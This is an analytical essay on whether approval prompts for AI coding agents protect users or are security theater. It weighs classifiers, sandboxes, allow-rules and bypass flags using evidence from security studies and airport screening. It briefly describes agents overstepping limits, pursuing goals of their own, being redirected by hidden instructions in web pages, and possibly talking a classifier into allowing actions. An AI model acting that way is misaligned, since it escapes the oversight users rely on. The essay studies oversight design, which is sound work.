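# Security Theater and Compliance Theater as Descriptions of AI Agent Approval Prompts

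## Approval prompts and the charge that they are theater

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to do things such as run commands on a computer, edit files, send email or make purchases, usually in a long series of steps toward a goal that a person has set. Some of those steps can destroy or leak data, so many agents pause before certain actions and display an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse one proposed action. Having a person answer these prompts one by one is called manual review, and it is common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found approval of individual actions in 15 of them.

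Some researchers and security writers regard approval prompts as security theater or compliance theater. Security theater makes people feel safer while doing little to make them safer. Compliance theater satisfies a rule in form without reducing the risk the rule is meant to address. Defenders reply that only the user knows what the user wanted, and that a well-placed prompt can prevent an irreversible mistake. Most of the dispute concerns coding agents, which work in a programmer's editor or command line and can produce dozens of prompts in a single task.

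### From proposed command to click

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project folder. The model inside the agent can only produce text, so to delete a file it writes a request to run a command such as `rm ./this-file.txt` in the shell, the computer's interface for typed commands. The harness, the program around the model, receives the request and checks it against a set of rules. In Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, searches and file reads run without a prompt, and a "deny" rule blocks a command outright, according to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*. If the rules neither allow nor block the command, the harness pauses and shows it to the programmer.

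The programmer can then answer in three ways, according to GitHub's configuration guide. A plain yes runs the command once. A second kind of yes approves the tool for the rest of the session, so a programmer who gives it when asked about deleting one file has also approved `rm -rf ./*`, which deletes nearly everything in the current folder. A no cancels the command and lets the programmer type a different instruction. After either yes, the operating system runs the command with the programmer's privileges, the output goes back to the model, and the model proposes its next step.

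Reviewing an agent's finished work cannot replace an approval prompt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, separates reviewing the code an agent writes from approving the actions it takes along the way, because the effects of an action may never appear in the code. For example, an agent could upload a password and leave no trace of the upload in the code it wrote.

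However, the prompt shows only a command, and the programmer has to work out its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of reports of file damage by agents, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

### Ways of asking less

Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this meant nobody could start a large task and walk away. Vendors and users have since found several ways to reduce the number of prompts.

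A standing allow-rule approves a type of action in advance. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the manual for agents in its code editor VS Code, lets a user approve a command prefix such as `npm run build`, a single web host or a single folder, either for one session or permanently. A narrow rule like this avoids repeated prompts at little risk. A rule that allows every Python command is riskier, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Microsoft warns that automatic approval of terminal commands is "not a security boundary", since an obfuscated command can get past the matching.

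A person can also approve a whole plan before work begins. Plans match the level at which programmers think about a task, and users reject them far more often than single commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But a plan only describes what the agent will do, and experienced developers tend to treat it as a reliable stand-in for the actions that follow. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi express concern about this habit in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

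A sandbox limits the files and network addresses that a command can reach, regardless of who approved the command. It does not assess intent, so an agent can still delete the wrong file inside the permitted folder. In VS Code, the sandbox still works when the user has turned prompts off, but it covers only terminal commands, not every tool. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes upkeep as the main drawback. Each new capability needs configuring, and any task that needs access to the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

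In automated review, a model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block an action. In Anthropic's version, auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project pass without a check, while shell commands, web requests and operations outside the project go to the classifier. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. Anything it flags gets a slower second pass with written reasoning. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system turns back to the user.

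Other vendors divide approval decisions differently. In VS Code's "Assisted permissions", an AI judge approves the calls it considers safe and sends the rest to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) describes a second agent that rules only on actions that would cross the sandbox boundary.

Users can also skip the checks with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in Claude Code or `--yolo` in Copilot CLI. GitHub advises using `--yolo` only in an isolated environment, and its *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a setting that lets company administrators forbid it.

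Vendors' defaults have diverged, and among Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, only Anthropic has by default taken routine approvals away from the user. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen a different default. On October 22, it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans, to begin the following week. Enterprise customers were to get notice before their default changed. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a sandbox with network access turned off and requests approval to go further. According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, the user reviews those requests by default. For its own staff, OpenAI turns on the automatic reviewer and keeps the sandbox compulsory. As of November 2026, Microsoft's VS Code requires manual approval by default, except for common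 read-only commands.

### Where the two terms come from

The security technologist Bruce Schneier coined "security theater" in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. Barry Popik reprints the passage in *Security Theater*, a collection of the phrase's early uses. Schneier accepts that a good countermeasure should provide a feeling of security as well as the reality, but he objects to measures that provide the feeling "instead of the reality". The phrase caught on as a description of airport screening after the September 11 attacks, and officials later used it too. In 2007 Kip Hawley, then head of the US Transportation Security Administration, applied it to his own agency's practice of confiscating cigarette lighters.

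"Compliance theater" follows the same pattern, as do the "enforcement theater" and "grievance theater" on Popik's list. Compliance theater satisfies an auditor, a regulator or a court, whereas security theater reassures the people a measure should protect.

An approval prompt can serve as both security theater and compliance theater. It reassures the programmer that the agent does nothing without approval, and it leaves a record that a named person agreed. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists a log that satisfies compliance requirements among the benefits of human approval. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but a log of clicks shows that someone was present and is little evidence of whether that person was paying attention.

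### The critics' case

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) says that if an approval policy raises alerts too readily, people rubber-stamp every one "until the gate is theater". The security newsletter Resilient Cyber called the human check a formality after Anthropic disclosed that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts. A speaker at a 2026 conference of OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, blamed the screen rather than the person, who may be approving a clean summary that leaves out the full command, the source of the data or later effects.

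Mitchell and colleagues, two of them at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society, make the most developed argument. They point out that someone who works with an agent is both pursuing a goal and supervising the system that pursues it. To supervise well, that person has to keep track of the agent's plan, past actions and current state, and judge each request as an expert would, at the agent's pace. Under this load, people fall back on quick habits such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a suggestion because the system made it. Mitchell and colleagues expect current designs to cause approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many similar prompts.

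In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready that operator is when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues think agents gradually do the same to their reviewers, and summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, they reward the confident, easily skimmed plans that tired reviewers approve, and those plans make the next reviewer even less careful.

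The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Research on older permission systems, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* summarizes, shows that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time. The claim of lasting skill loss relies on studies of other uses of AI, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot's help. The paper describes the training loop only as "potential". The charge against today's prompts can hold without skill loss or the training loop, since people who have lost no skill can still stop reading the prompts.

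The paper would keep human reviewers but have them record their own view before seeing the agent's, review related changes as one batch, take enforced breaks, and occasionally face a planted error. It expects resistance because users may dislike systems that slow them down. It also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that people only have to weigh the results a search engine returns, but they must authorize an agent's actions while a longer plan is already running. It argues against relying on better explanations because users seldom study the details and the explanations may be wrong.

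### The defenders' case

AWS agrees with much of this diagnosis and recommends risk-tiered approval, in which people see only the decisions they can improve. It reasons that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, while sending none leaves the agent with no limits. In AWS's baseline, an agent reads data freely, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. The reviewer sees the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. If nobody answers in time, the request moves to someone else or the system defaults to a safe choice, usually blocking the action. Standing approvals must name a specific command or resource, and an administrator must be able to revoke them. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* likewise makes human approval the exception.

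Sorting agent actions into risk tiers is difficult. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the final decision, because an attacker's text could persuade a language model to mark a dangerous request as safe. But fixed rules work poorly for commands like `python3 setup.py`, where the danger is in the script rather than the command. Anthropic instead used a model and hid the untrusted text from it. People also disagree about the tiers. When reviewers labeled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A coding agent makes low-risk changes all day, so a team that applied AWS's baseline to each file edit would bring back the frequent prompts it was trying to avoid. The guidance is better suited to company workflows with separate reviewers. AWS sells tools for such workflows, and it offers no measurements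 of how well the tiers work.

Wang and colleagues argue that a person should stay involved because a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out facts that decide whether an action is acceptable, and no model can recover information that nobody gave it. They add that a model judging another model is open to the same manipulation. They still consider present approval prompts badly broken, and call users "OK-button machines". One of their supporting arguments, that none of the 21 products they studied relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, was soon outdated. Within four months, Anthropic had made a classifier that does this its default. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption, but it still tells customers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

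The two camps disagree less than the word "theater" suggests. Both think that a stream of near-identical prompts wears people out, and both would keep a person involved in some decisions. But they don't share an account of the danger. Anthropic's engineers list four reasons why an agent might do something harmful: it oversteps while trying to help, it misjudges how far an action reaches, an attacker's hidden instructions redirect it, or it pursues a goal of its own. A programmer who glances at a delete command may know at once that a colleague still needs the folder, but can't tell from that glance that a web page supplied the command. What evidence would show that an approval prompt protects anyone, and against which of these dangers?

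## Definitions and tests that separate theater from protection

Anyone who calls an approval prompt theater claims that it reassures somebody and that it does little to reduce the danger. These claims need different evidence. A survey can measure how safe programmers feel when an agent asks before acting, but not how many harmful commands they stop.

### Feeling secure and being secure

*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) treats security as both a reality and a feeling. The reality depends on how likely harms are and how well countermeasures work against them, while the feeling depends on how people react to those harms and countermeasures.

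The feeling of security and the reality can combine in four ways. A person may be safe and feel safe, or be in danger and know it. Schneier writes in *The Feeling and Reality of Security* (2008) that the two match most of the time. But people can also be safe and feel afraid, like travelers who drive because they fear flying, or feel safe without being any safer. His example of the last case in *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) is the guard who looks at photo IDs in an office lobby. The uniform and the inspection look like security, but nobody has explained how checking that a visitor has a photo ID protects the building.

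Programmers who use agents can misjudge their safety in either direction. A programmer who runs an agent on a disposable copy of a project and still worries over every command is safer than he feels. Another who lets an agent work on a laptop full of company passwords, and relaxes because it asks for approval first, may be less safe than she feels.

Schneier expects people's feeling of security to come to match reality when they see enough good and bad outcomes to draw a conclusion and emotion doesn't distort their judgment. People will soon learn from crime rates if a burglar alarm is useless, but a national antiterrorism system is harder to judge if no attacks occurred before or after it was introduced. Approval prompts are more like the antiterrorism system, because most commands are harmless and a harmful one, such as a quiet upload of a password, may leave nothing for the programmer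 to notice.

### When reassurance is worth having

In a 2007 essay, Schneier defends some security theater. He had visited a maternity ward where every newborn wore an ankle bracelet that would set off an alarm at the door. Abductors had taken about 233 infants in the United States over 22 years, against about 4 million births a year, so a baby's risk was around 1 in 375,000, compared with an infant mortality rate of 1 in 145. Schneier concluded that hospitals used the bracelets mainly to comfort mothers when doctors took their babies away for tests. Since the bracelets were cheap and the fear far exceeded the risk, he thought the comfort justified the expense.

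He says much the same about tamper-resistant packaging, which drug makers introduced after poisonings in the 1980s. A poisoner can push a syringe through the seal, but the packaging reduced people's exaggerated fear to a level closer to the actual risk, which was minimal. He also concedes that posting National Guard troops in airports after September 11 was probably right, although their guns had no bullets.

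Schneier himself acknowledges some limits to the defense. He says theater usually costs more than it is worth, and too much of it makes people feel safer than they are. By 2009 he wanted leaders to calm the public by acting calmly, writing that "it's not security theater we need". *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (Glaskowsky, 2008) welcomes the defense but still calls theater "a kind of fraud". It also reports an audience objection at one of Schneier's talks that if the danger later grows, people will still feel reassured and underestimate it.

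The same defense might justify an approval prompt that stops nothing if the user is a beginner who is too nervous to let an agent touch even a spare copy of a project. It works badly for someone who already trusts the agent too much, because more reassurance would only make them less careful. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains why such trust is common. When a system works reliably, it is rational to attend to something else, and a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

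The bracelet also differs from the prompt because the mother it reassures is not the one protecting her baby while a doctor has it, so the ward loses little when she relaxes. An approval prompt, however, relies on the alertness of the person it reassures. The objection from Schneier's audience applies too, because an agent may gain new tools or wider access while its user keeps habits formed with an earlier version.

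### Procedures that serve an audience

Theater can also give the organization that uses it real protection against lawsuits. Schneier points out that a hospital that puts bracelets on newborns to prevent abductions has a better defense in court, because a jury may respond more to a weeping mother than to abduction statistics.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a classic sociology paper, offers a general theory of such benefits. Organizations adopt departments, rules and procedures partly to coordinate work and partly because courts, investors and the public expect them. A No Smoking sign helps a building's owner avoid a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Managers may commission economic forecasts that nobody reads or believes, and if the plan fails, they can show they followed a prudent procedure.

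Expected procedures often conflict with efficient work. Organizations can manage this conflict by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure for outsiders to see while letting daily work depart from it. Meyer and Rowan predict that these organizations will avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap. They mention hospitals that try to ignore cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement. A company that stores every approval of an agent's actions but never checks whether its reviewers catch bad actions would fit this pattern. Meyer and Rowan think decoupling can make organizations ineffective, but also that shared commitment to the formal structure may get people to do their best.

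Legal rules can reward companies for appearing compliant. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, examines US laws that reduce or remove a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance program. Courts and regulators find effectiveness hard to judge, especially after the event, and companies can easily copy its outward signs. Under the federal sentencing guidelines that Krawiec cites, failing to prevent an offense does not by itself prove a program ineffective. This is reasonable because no program stops every offense, but it means that an offense, the most obvious evidence that a program is a sham, is never enough alone to prove it.

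Krawiec found little evidence that compliance programs reduced misconduct and argued that they may largely be window-dressing. If so, a company that profits from breaking the law can buy some protection from liability without changing its conduct. Honest companies also spend money on these programs, because the law treats companies without one harshly.

People who operate a control can also mislead themselves. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) study safety activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted, and find examples in both accidents and everyday safety work. An activity has probative value if it helps establish whether something is true. Simple arithmetic shows when an approval has probative value.

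Suppose a reviewer approves 95 percent of safe commands and 95 percent of dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an approved command is dangerous equal the odds before review multiplied by 95/95, so they don't change. A second reviewer approves 95 percent of safe commands but only 19 percent of dangerous ones, so approval cuts the odds of danger to a fifth. If dangerous commands are rare, the two reviewers will have almost the same overall approval rate, even though only the second provides protection.

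### What a reviewer needs in order to stop anything

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, looks for compliance theater in how an agent system runs rather than in the policy that describes it. An approval step may seem to decide what happens next on a workflow diagram but, in the running system, only record a click that can't change the action that follows. An approval step can also fail open, letting the action through without a decision when a component is missing or an error occurs.

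Jarmak distinguishes mechanical gates from attentional ones. A mechanical gate blocks an action until some condition holds, such as a valid signature, but the condition may have little to do with the danger. An attentional gate presents evidence to a person and requires a decision, but the person may click without looking at the evidence. An approval prompt is both, because the harness waits for an answer and the value of that answer depends on human attention.

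For the human part, Jarmak uses four conditions from Sterz and colleagues, who ask what a person needs in order to reduce risk reliably.

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference. A broken stop button offers only a "pseudo-option". A working button that halts an entire production line offers a real choice, even though pressing it is disruptive. Refusing an agent's command usually makes a difference because the harness has not run it yet. But the refusal achieves little if the agent can get the same result by a route that needs no approval. A programmer who approved the tool for the whole session also won't see later prompts for it, and so has no chance to refuse.

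Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would change. Jarmak considers code review an unusually favorable case, because a reviewer can inspect the exact changes, run tests, read the history and delay the merge. A programmer who sees a prompt for `python3 setup.py` could also open the script and read it, but the task stops until they answer.

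Self-control means being able to choose any available course of action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, they count the oversight as ineffective, even though the overseer has done nothing wrong. Approval fatigue is a similar failure of self-control. A quick reaction can still count as self-control, as when a worker hits the stop button by reflex just before a robot injures someone.

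A person has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. Conflicting duties can undermine these intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct an AI system's unfairness, which may mean inviting people who look less suitable. A programmer using an agent has a similar conflict, because refusing a command may protect the files but delays the task. Designers have only limited influence over intentions, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

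Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. Jarmak notes that they do not empirically validate a universal test.

The four conditions also describe the reviewer rather than the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A reviewer could meet all four conditions and still prevent no harm, if a sandbox would have blocked every action the reviewer refused. Reviewers can also add risk by overruling a system that was right.

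### Seven tests

These accounts lead to seven questions about any protective measure:

1. Is a threat named? Without one, nobody can say what success or failure would look like.
2. Can the person, or the device that does the job, stop the action?
3. Can they see what matters before the action takes effect?
4. Do they detect the threat under realistic conditions? Someone who can spot a bad command in a quiet demonstration may miss it when busy and eager to finish.
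5. Does the measure add protection beyond what the other safeguards already provide?
6. Is that added protection worth its cost in money, time and attention?
7. Does responsibility follow control?

A reviewer's detection rate does not measure how much protection the reviewer adds. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful uploads, a sandbox would block 90 of them, and a reviewer refuses 30, for a detection rate of 30 percent. If the sandbox would have blocked those 30 anyway, the reviewer has prevented no harm. If the 30 include all 10 uploads that the sandbox would have missed, the reviewer and the sandbox together stop every upload.

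A measure that protects people is not theater, even if it takes more money or effort than the protection is worth. The money and effort should still be assessed separately, especially when a measure takes human effort every time. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research observes that a mistaken belief in a measure wastes little if most of the money or effort is spent once, at the start. Measures that keep requiring money or effort can waste far more, and approval prompts take effort each time they appear.

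The question about responsibility comes from another claim by Sterz and colleagues, that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer who could not have known that a command was dangerous is therefore not morally responsible for failing to stop it, even if the log names them as the approver. Legal responsibility may differ. When the named person lacks the necessary authority, information, tools or time, Jarmak says an organization can either provide what is missing or move responsibility to someone who already has it.

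People seem to notice when they lack control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a system whose drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. These are self-reported feelings, so they don't show whether a meaningful choice would have made the participants better at preventing crashes.

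### A cockpit door, an ID check and a shell command

The answers depend on the threat, so the table has two cases for a shell-command prompt. In one, the agent mistakenly tries to delete files somebody needs. In the other, hidden instructions on a web page lead it to upload private data.

| Test | Locked cockpit door | Office ID check | Prompt: mistaken deletion | Prompt: hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
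| Named threat | A passenger forcing a way in | Usually none | Loss of needed files | Theft of data |
| Power to stop it | Yes | Yes, the guard can refuse entry | Yes, if a prompt appears | Yes, if a prompt appears |
| Sight of what matters | Little needed | No, a card does not show intent | Often, if the folder's name is clear | Rarely, since the source is missing |
| Realistic detection | Little needed | Catches a missing card | Depends on attention | Doubtful |
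| Added protection | Probably some | None shown | Some, if there is no backup | Some, if the network is open |
| Cost | Mostly at installation | Staff and visitors' time every day | An interruption per prompt | An interruption per prompt |
| Responsibility follows control | Yes, the crew control the door | No, if the guard must answer for hidden intent | Mostly | No, if the user must answer for text nobody showed them |

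The cockpit door does well largely because it stops every passenger, so the crew don't have to judge who is a hijacker. *Bruce Schneier gives another interview* (2011), a post on the personal blog The Daily Parker, credits reinforced doors and vigilant passengers, rather than body scanners, with making another September 11 impossible in the United States. The post gives no measurements, and if passengers would now overpower a hijacker anyway, the door adds less protection than it appears to. The door also doesn't protect against a pilot who intends harm, and it could keep out the people trying to stop him.

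The ID check does not protect against terrorism because, as Schneier points out in a post collected under *Entries Tagged "security theater"*, terrorists have IDs. But if the company gives the guard a list of former employees who have threatened their colleagues, the guard can use the same check to identify the people on it. The check could still fail in practice, but the reason for calling it theater no longer applies.

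How much a shell-command prompt protects also depends on the threat. It adds little protection against a mistaken deletion if the files are easy to restore, and a good deal if they are not, provided the programmer reads the folder's name. Whether they still do so on the fortieth prompt of the day is an empirical question. Even close reading may not help against hidden instructions unless the prompt also shows where the command came from.

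### Deceit and misplaced credit

Schneier's two definitions of security theater suggest different answers to whether it requires an intent to deceive. In 2007 he defined it by its purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". In 2009 he defined it by its effect, as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. The maternity bracelet fits the first definition better than the second. Hospitals may use it mainly for comfort, but it triggers an alarm at the door, so it probably gives some protection.

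The argument that theater requires deceit rests partly on the word itself, since actors pretend. Glaskowsky's talk of fraud fits that reading, as does Schneier's 2008 description of people who provide only the feeling of security and hope that nobody notices. But Meyer and Rowan describe organizations full of people who believe in their procedures, and say the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent". Krawiec thinks most managers sincerely want to prevent violations, yet the law pushes even these managers toward programs that may not work.

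The organizational evidence makes the designer's intent a poor test for separating theater from protection. If an agent deletes someone's files, the loss is the same whether the designer of the approval prompt was cynical or sincere. Intent does matter for blame, and it can change. A company may begin in good faith, but if it learns that its reviewers catch nothing and still advertises human oversight, it is deceiving its customers.

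A safeguard is theater only if people credit it with protection it doesn't provide. An owner who knows that a smoke alarm's battery is dead can replace it, but one who thinks the alarm works has no reason to. Similarly, a manager who believes that someone checks every agent action may see less need to pay for backups or a sandbox. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

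Whether a prompt is theater also depends on who credits it with protection. A programmer might approve every prompt, knowing that this achieves nothing, and rely on backups and a sandbox instead. The prompts are useless to him but don't mislead him. If his employer cites the same prompts in a security questionnaire as proof of human control, they become compliance theater for the customer who reads it.

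### Whether "theater" only means a measure someone dislikes

Confident opinions about security can change quickly. In his lecture *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Herley recalls a 2009 dispute about whether computers should hide passwords as people type them. Schneier took a side, drew intense argument online, and within a week wrote that he had "probably" been wrong. Herley's paper cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed greatly on which advice mattered most for ordinary users. If experts disagree this much, calling a security measure theater could be little more than a matter of taste.

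Herley argues that people justify security measures by calling them necessary, a claim that no observation can refute. To call a measure necessary is to say that every system that will never suffer a bad outcome uses it. One such system without the measure would refute the claim. But nobody can observe that a system will never suffer a bad outcome, because one that has been safe for years may still fail tomorrow.

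By contrast, one successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is sufficient. Herley concludes that new attacks can always justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify removing one. Requirements therefore accumulate until they become absurd. Someone who follows the usual advice for 100 accounts, with a separate random 40-bit password for each, has to remember 4,000 bits of passwords and another 525 bits to match them to the accounts. Herley compares this to memorizing 1,362 digits of pi.

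The same logic applies to the claim that an agent is unsafe unless a person approves each command. Ten years without an accident would not refute it. Developers can still remove a prompt because it is inconvenient, as Anthropic's change of default shows, but the inconvenience is not evidence about whether the prompt protects users.

Defenders can make the weaker claim that prompts improve security. This is also hard to refute, because a measure may be useful even when its users fare no better than other people. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks, and a prompt behind a good sandbox may likewise matter only when the sandbox fails. Attackers may also ignore the weakness that a measure fixes while an easier one is available. And the harm may be too rare to measure. Herley estimates that a study of an attack that hits one user in a million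 each year would need to follow millions of users for several years.

His remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference:

Outcome(with the measure | condition) > Outcome(without the measure | condition)

The condition in a security claim has to be precise. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because a defender can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. A testable claim about prompts might be that when an agent tries to delete a folder outside the project, users who see a prompt lose fewer files they wanted than users who don't. If both groups lose the same number under that condition, the claim is wrong. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) makes the related proposal that researchers should keep revising security claims as counterexamples appear.

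Critics have to meet the same standard. A user approving one harmful command proves that prompts are insufficient, but not that they are useless. To call a measure theater, critics need to explain why it makes little difference to a particular threat.

Kip Hawley gave a testable reason for calling his own agency's confiscation of lighters theater. As *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* recounts, the rule followed a failed shoe bombing, but a terrorist could ignite a bomb just as well with small batteries. Evidence that batteries don't work would count against his argument, whether or not anyone likes the rule. A critic of approval prompts can be equally specific by claiming, for example, that users don't stop commands that come from hidden instructions. A realistic trial in which users refused most of those commands while approving ordinary ones would prove that critic wrong.

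## Tests with planted threats

Dangerous commands are rare and can get through unnoticed, so watching ordinary work reveals little about whether reviewers stop them. A tester can instead plant a harmless imitation of a threat, such as a fake bomb in a suitcase or a destructive command that will never run, and record whether the reviewer stops it. Because the tester knows how many threats were planted, the share stopped gives a detection rate.

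The share of planted threats that reviewers catch depends on who plants them, how often they appear and whether the reviewers expect them. Government testers have tried for years to smuggle fake weapons past US airport screeners, and many of the arguments about their results apply equally to people who approve an AI agent's commands.

### Covert tests at US airports

Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in ABC News's *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. They cited officials briefed on the work of the inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). In one test, a screener patted down a tester who had set off the metal detector but missed the fake explosive taped to his back.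 Government officials confirmed the 67 failures to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, although a department spokesperson objected that such numbers never look good out of context.

The official results are classified, so the figure still comes from a leak. Inspector General John Roth described the tests publicly that November in a statement to Congress, *TSA* (Roth, 2015). His auditors had run them at eight airports, though the press had reported "dozens". He called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across all eight, including the airports with private screeners.

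In 2013, TSA head John Pistole explained earlier failures of this kind to Congress by saying that the agency's own red team, the staff who play the attacker, were "super terrorists" who knew every protocol and could hide things better than any real terrorist. That doesn't explain the 2015 failures, because Roth's testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. But Roth also said that they tested the whole checkpoint, and that people, technology and procedures all failed. The 67 failures therefore don't show how often a screener overlooked something in plain view, because a screener has nothing to notice if a scanner raises no alarm.

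The inspector general ran another round of tests in 2017. The short public summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), reports weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures but gives no numbers. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes an unnamed source who said the checkpoints failed more than half the time. When ABC News suggested 80 percent, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." CBS News put the figure at over 70 percent, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *TSA agents routinely fail to spot threats, federal investigation finds*. ABC's source described the result as an improvement on 2015, but nobody outside the government can check that claim.

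Two years later, the inspector general's office told Congress that the 2017 round had covered 20 airports and that its four covert tests since 2014 agreed with TSA's internal tests (Bumgardner, 2019, *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA’s Security Operations*). This agreement makes it less likely that the auditors had set unfair tests.

TSA's internal tests made screeners look better than they were. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* explains that screeners at 40 airports caught more planted items when local TSA staff ran the tests than when outside contractors did. Small airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognize. TSA then redesigned its testing, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit for Congress, found that one of the two TSA offices running covert tests still couldn't vouch for its results. The other office had reported nine vulnerabilities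 since 2015, and by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them through its process for doing so.

On November 1, 2025, the inspector general issued a report on a more recent round of tests. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Investigators had asked whether scanners could find threats in shoes well enough to support a new policy of letting passengers keep them on. By March 2026 the inspector general was still waiting for TSA's formal response. No detection rate from this round is public.

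If the leaked figures are right, checkpoints were very poor at finding hidden weapons in 2015 and still poor in 2017. Roth nevertheless told Congress that "there is no easy substitute for the checkpoint", because 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers had been unknown to the intelligence services. Covert tests also don't count the people a checkpoint deters, or measure how much it adds to TSA's other layers of security. Bumgardner counts 20 layers in all.

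### Why people miss rare threats

TSA screens about 2 million passengers a day, and almost none of them carry a bomb. That rarity makes detection harder, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how many bags contained a target. When the share fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts.

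*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible causes of this effect. People who seldom find a target may give up each search sooner, demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or look less at the items that most resemble one.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a single session, they missed 12 percent. Half the cases in that session had cancer, but a special session may also have sharpened their attention for other reasons.

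The rarity of each item also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from about 200 million searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game about X-raying luggage. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Some of these misses are slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people who rarely see a target get into the habit of answering quickly, and that they can correct many of their errors if given the chance. An approval prompt often gives no such chance, because the command may already have run when a programmer realizes the mistake a second after pressing Enter.

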